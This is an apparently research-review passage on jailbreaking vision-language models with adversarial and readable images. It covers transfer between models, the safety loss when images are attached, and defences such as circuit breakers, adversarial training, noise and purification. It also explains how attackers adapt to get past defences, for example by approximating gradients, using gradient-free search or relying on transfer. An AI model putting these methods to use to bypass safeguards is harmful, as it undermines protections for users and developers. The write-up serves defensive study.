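The attack images transferred only to models very similar to those they were made for. In one experiment, the target model had the same starting weights as the attacked model and differed only in being trained on extra data. The images raised its score for harmful and useful answers, as graded by Claude 3 Opus, from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Images made for one VLM also lost most of their effect as that VLM continued training. Images made by attacking eight very similar models together transferred strongly to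 a ninth, except when developers had trained the ninth model's connector separately before training the rest.

Earlier results on whether image attacks transfer between models were mixed. Bailey and colleagues made a single image that forced an exact sentence from two models, with success rates of 99.8% and 80.6%, but it scored 0% on a third. Qi and colleagues reported some transfer. An image made for MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, another Vicuna-based model, and from 9.2% to 17.9% on LLaVA. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that toxicity increased but don't regard this as full jailbreaking, which requires harmful answers that help the user.

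If adversarial images don't transfer between models, the argument against image inputs is much weaker for closed models. The easy attacks described in the second premise would then be available mainly to people who already have the weights, and they can often remove a model's safety training by retraining it instead. Image attacks by third parties would still matter, because many companies build products on open models, and a hostile web page could target the users of those products.

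Schaeffer and colleagues largely failed to find transferable images "despite serious efforts", but they stress that they don't claim such images are impossible. Text attacks also transfer inconsistently. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) optimised texts on pairs of open VLMs and tried them on 14 others. The success rate of a single attack ranged from 0% on some models to 100% on others, and was often higher when the models shared a language model.

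### Why text might transfer better

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image attacks may transfer poorly between models because there are so many possible images. A typical GCG text has around 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, while the 512 × 512 pictures they optimised have about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A search can therefore find a picture that exploits the quirks of one particular model, or of eight, without hitting on a weakness that other models share. The larger search space would then help an attacker who has the weights but hinder one who doesn't. This can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial pictures for image classifiers have a similar amount of freedom and often do transfer.

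Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation for this difference. Suppose one network computes its output as w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w is a list of weights. A second network stores the same information in a different coordinate system, using Q⁻¹φ(x) with weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two networks give identical outputs for every input, so any attack that changes x works equally well on both. But an attack that adds the same vector δ to both internal representations shifts the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ, which are generally not equal.

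If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most effective change for the first network, the effect on the second is as likely to help the attacker as to hurt. Its average size, as a fraction of the effect on the first network, is about

√(2 / πH)

where H is the number of entries in the representation. With 4,096 entries, a common size in language models, only about 1.2% of the effect would carry over.

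Gupta and colleagues argue that although a picture is an input, from the language model's side it acts more like a change to its internal representation, so an image attack on one VLM need not transfer to another. Language models learn from broadly similar text, but each VLM's connector translates pictures in its own way. Gupta and colleagues compared VLMs on the same pictures and found that no pair had similar vectors just after the connector.

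They also tried bypassing the encoder and connector by directly optimising the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks did transfer between VLMs, which is good evidence that the connector is the obstacle. This also fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that training the connector separately was enough to block transfer between otherwise similar models. However, the mathematical model is a simplification, because real networks differ by more than a rotation. The account also does not directly cover models such as Chameleon, which has no connector of this kind but where Rando and colleagues also failed to get image attacks to transfer.

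On this account, the protection is an unintended result of how developers build VLMs, and it could disappear. Gupta and colleagues cite research suggesting that the internal representations of different models become more alike as the models grow, which would make image attacks more likely to transfer. In 2026, Yang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Multi-Faceted Attack* that an image optimised on one open model had a 44.3% success rate across nine other models, including commercial ones. Developers of closed models therefore can't rely on private weights to protect against optimised images, even though most attempts at transfer have failed.

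## Whether text safety training and image defences can protect the image channel

Text safety training can fail on images in two ways. A model may refuse a typed request but comply when an ordinary, readable picture accompanies or conveys the same request. Or it may handle ordinary pictures well but comply when an attacker has optimised the pixels against it. Only failure on optimised images depends on continuity, because an attack with a readable picture doesn't require gradients. Failure on readable images is a gap in what the model has learned, which more training examples may close.

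### Ordinary pictures

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a harmless picture weakens refusals. Three open VLMs, all built on Vicuna, were given 1,110 harmful requests that could be answered without an image. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered unsafely 1.91% of the time with text alone and 61.53% of the time with a harmless picture attached. With a blank image the rate was still 56.87%, so the picture's content can't have been the main cause. Replacing the picture with a written caption raised the rate only to 5.52%. The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B was safer, but its rate still rose from 0.68% with text alone to 31.80% with a picture.

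To find out why, Liu and colleagues compared the models' hidden states, the vectors a model computes internally as it processes an input. Inputs with an image formed a separate cluster from inputs without one. Vicuna had learned to refuse on text, so an image might move the model into a region where that training has less effect. They tested this by reversing the move:

h* = h(text, picture) + α[h(text) − h(text, blank image)]

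Here h is the hidden state for a given input, and the bracketed term is the effect of removing a meaningless image. Adding this term should cancel the effect of having an image while keeping the information in this particular one. The factor α sets the strength of the correction, and a value of about 1 worked well. Without retraining, the correction cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers from 61.53% to 3.15%, and its scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by only about two points each. Vicuna had evidently kept the refusals it learned from text, but the image had stopped them from taking effect.

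Fine-tuning the same model on safety examples that included images also reduced the rate, to between 0.23% and 2.03% depending on the method. Developers can therefore largely fix the problem for plain harmful requests. Even before this fine-tuning, adding a picture made less difference on 330 jailbreak prompts collected mostly from the internet. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered these unsafely 12.73% of the time with text alone and 21.52% with a picture.

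Bailey and colleagues suggest a different cause, that fine-tuning a model to use images erodes its earlier safety training. Both explanations could be true, but the text-only results are evidence against erosion as the main one here, because LLaVA-1.5-7B still refused nearly everything without an image after visual fine-tuning.

In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) gave six newer, leading models harmful requests in two matched forms, one conveyed by the picture itself and one in text. In their best-known result, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 40.9% of requests in visual form and 10.7% in text form within five attempts. On a single attempt, the rates were 15.1% and 4.4%.

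That result isn't typical. The paper compares the two forms 23 times, using four ways of conveying the requests. The visual form succeeded more often in 11 comparisons and the text form in 12. In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 itself showed the opposite pattern, complying with 39.6% of requests in text form and 13.8% in visual form. The model usually mattered more than the form. GPT-5.2 complied with less than 15% of requests in every visual test, while Gemini 3 Flash complied with 97.5% in one.

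Azulay and colleagues conclude that text safety training does not automatically carry over to harmful requests made visually. Their results support this for some models and some kinds of picture, but don't show that readable images are generally more dangerous than text. The results may also understate the risk, because many visual requests failed when the model misread the picture, not because it refused. Models with better vision could therefore be easier to attack this way.

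### A text-trained defence that held against images

Rando and colleagues found that a defence trained only on text had some effect against optimised images on Chameleon, the model that turns images into tokens, so text training can carry over to images. The defence, called circuit breakers, trains the model to disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful answers before the answer comes out, rather than teaching it to recognise harmful requests.

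They then optimised new images against the protected model. The image attack's success rate fell from 71.3% to 0% with one of their two approximations of the image tokeniser, and from 70.0% to 3.8% with the other. The text attack's success rate fell less, from 63.8% to 10.0%. The defence may have carried over to images because the model's internal states before a harmful answer are similar whether the request comes as text or as an image.

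This result has several limitations. Single images designed to work on many requests still succeeded up to 10% of the time. The protected model often produced gibberish, so some attacks failed because the answer was incoherent, not because the model refused, and a defence that makes a model unusable has little value. Rando and colleagues also kept the attack's original objective instead of designing one to get round circuit breakers. Finally, the result comes from one model with an unusual design. In an ordinary VLM, image vectors don't have to correspond to any token, so an attacker might be able to reach internal states that text training never covered.

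Perplexity filtering is another text defence that did not carry over to images. Optimised text often looks like nonsense, and some filters catch it by measuring perplexity, which is how improbable each token is under the model. The text attack raised the prompt's average perplexity, but the jailbreak pictures had lower perplexity than ordinary pictures, so such a filter would let them through.

### Adversarial training since 2014

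Ordinary safety training seems to protect even less than circuit breakers do. Schaeffer and colleagues found that optimising a jailbreak image took about as long whether or not the language model had undergone safety training. Protection against optimised images probably has to come from defences against adversarial examples, which researchers have been working on since 2013.

The most durable defence is also one of the oldest. In adversarial training, developers attack the network while training it and teach it the correct answer for the altered pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues used the training loss

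½J(x) + ½J(x + ε·sign ∇J(x))

where J measures how wrong the network is about picture x. The first half is ordinary training. The second half trains on a copy of the picture in which every pixel value has moved by ε in the direction that increases the error. The network generates these copies afresh as its weights change, so it always trains against attacks on its current version.

On handwritten digits, this reduced the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network still assigned an average probability of 81.4% to its remaining wrong answers. The attacks were also weak, taking only a single step along the gradient.

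RobustBench, the public benchmark that Bailey and colleagues cite, tracks the progress of image defences against stronger attacks. Its best-known leaderboard uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network still labels correctly after the attack. An ordinary network scores 94.78% on unaltered pictures and 0% under attack.

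| Year of entry | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2020 | 65.88% |
| 2023 | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

The 2018 entry used adversarial training with many-step attacks. The 2024 entry, which required 300 million synthetic training pictures, was still at the top in April 2026. The leaderboard had no entries from after 2024 at that point, so the lack of progress may partly reflect fewer submissions. Bailey and colleagues inferred from the rise between 2020 and 2023 that if image hijacks are as hard to prevent, the problem could last for years. The three points gained since 2023 give little reason to disagree.

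"A decade without a solution" is therefore fair, although the rise from 0% to nearly 74% is a large improvement. The benchmark score overstates the gain in security because it is an average over pictures that someone else chose. A person trying to jailbreak a model can choose the starting picture and needs only one that works.

Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with normally trained models. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard above, the robust models averaged 12.0 percentage points below the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from older or weaker network designs, and it shrank to 7.6 points when robust models were compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the corresponding gaps were 17.9 and 8.5 points, even though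 the attacker's budget was only half as large. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models trailed the best ordinary model by 5.9 points. A company selling a general-purpose assistant might hesitate to accept even that loss for protection against attacks that most of its users will never see.

### Why strong-looking defences failed

Many other defences looked strong when published but later failed. A gradient-based attack can fail because there is no adversarial example nearby or because the defence has made the gradient useless. In the second case, the adversarial examples still exist, but the usual way of finding them no longer works. A defence can cause this by accident if it adds a step that has no gradient or that changes at random.

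An attacker who knows about the defence can adapt. They could replace the step that blocks gradients with a smooth approximation, as Rando and colleagues did with Chameleon's tokeniser. They could also test many changes to the image directly, without using gradients, or create the image on a similar undefended network and rely on the attack transferring to the defended one.

RobustBench lists several defences that scored lower under such attacks. One added a new component to an existing robust network and scored 71.28% in the standard test. When images made to attack the original network were used on the new one, its score fell to 64.20%, below the original network's own 66.56%. The new component had apparently made the network slightly easier to fool while raising its score in the standard test. Another defence fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. A third would have led the table with 75.28%, but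 its score fell to 73.10%. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 score below 1.5%.

Adversarial training has held up better than defences that hide the gradient because it changes the weights so that an attacker following the true gradient achieves less. However, it mainly protects against the kinds of image changes used in training, which are usually kept within a fixed size limit.

### Pictures that don't need to look normal

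The budget on these benchmarks models an attacker who wants the altered picture to pass for the original. Qi and colleagues point out that this limit doesn't apply to users who attack their own model, and Bailey and colleagues likewise treat unconstrained images as the most relevant case for jailbreaks.

This weakens the comparison with RobustBench, whose scores may overstate the protection a defence would give. A network that resists every change of up to 8/255 could still fail on a picture with larger changes. Defenders can't solve this by training with no limit on the changes, because enough change can turn any picture into any other, leaving no "correct" answer for the model to preserve. A developer would instead have to specify which answers are unacceptable for any image, which is closer to the aim of safety training than to that of image classification.

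### Defences built for vision-language models

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested whether adversarial training helps a whole VLM. They rebuilt LLaVA-1.5-7B with different image encoders and attacked each version with full access to its weights. The table gives average accuracy on questions about pictures and average CIDEr score, which measures how closely a model's captions match ones people wrote. Higher is better for both. "Attacked" scores are those under their strongest attack with a budget of 8/255.

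| Version of LLaVA | Questions, normal | Questions, attacked | Captions, normal | Captions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP encoder | 54.6 | 0 | 100.3 | 1.1 |
| CLIP fine-tuned for robustness (FARE) | 48.5 | 14.2 | 87.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoder with large-scale adversarial pretraining | 51.9 | 25.9 | 96.1 | 41.6 |
| The same encoder, plus adversarial training of the VLM | 49.4 | 30.2 | 92.1 | 43.5 |

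The best encoder was trained on adversarial versions of a huge collection of captioned web images. FARE starts from an ordinary CLIP encoder and has to keep its outputs close to CLIP's so that existing VLMs can use it, which seems to limit how robust it can become. Adversarial training of the VLM helped only when the encoder was already robust. With standard CLIP, it lowered question accuracy without an attack from 54.5 to 36.5 and left accuracy under attack at about zero. The biggest gains therefore require replacing the encoder and retraining the VLM, so a developer can't easily add this protection to a finished model.

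Robust encoders also helped against attacks that try to control the output precisely, where images had their greatest advantage over text. When Malik and colleagues tried to force specific captions, they succeeded nearly every time against standard CLIP. FARE failed to resist at the larger attack budget, while the versions with the better encoder largely resisted at both budgets tested. The test used only 25 pictures, with three target captions for each. The robust models also produced substantially less toxic text under jailbreak attacks at several budgets, although nobody had trained them against jailbreaks. But even the best version lost about two-fifths of its question-answering accuracy under the strongest attack.

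Disturbing the picture before the model sees it takes less computation. Malik and colleagues added random noise to images given to the standard CLIP version, and performance under attack rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on normal pictures. Training on noisy pictures had done almost nothing for Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier, but here the noise disrupts a carefully calculated pattern that is already in the picture. Measurements inside the model support this explanation. As the noise increased, the similarity between the features of attacked pictures and those of the clean originals rose from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

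Malik and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who knew that the model would add noise and optimised each picture over many noisy copies. The defence still helped, but it did not withstand fully adaptive attackers with complete access, and the researchers recommend it only where the attacker doesn't know exactly what happens to the image. Many commercial services meet that condition, but an open model that attackers can run themselves does not. Changing the text prompt, for instance by warning the model that someone may have tampered with the picture, made little difference to the standard model.

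Image purification adds noise to a picture, then uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove the noise and reconstruct a natural-looking picture. This is meant to remove the attacker's pattern along with the noise. Qi and colleagues found that purification helped against their jailbreak images. It could also help against pictures that look like static, since it doesn't assume that the attacker made only small changes to an image. But an attacker who knows about the purifier can account for it when optimising the image.

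Developers can also screen the model's replies instead of its image inputs. In one test by Azulay and colleagues, a small text classifier flagged most of the harmful replies and rarely flagged refusals. The classifier receives only text, so an attacker can influence it only through the words the model writes. It should therefore also help against optimised images, although they tested it only on readable ones. It would help less against third-party attacks on assistants, where the output, such as a command to send an email, can look harmless.
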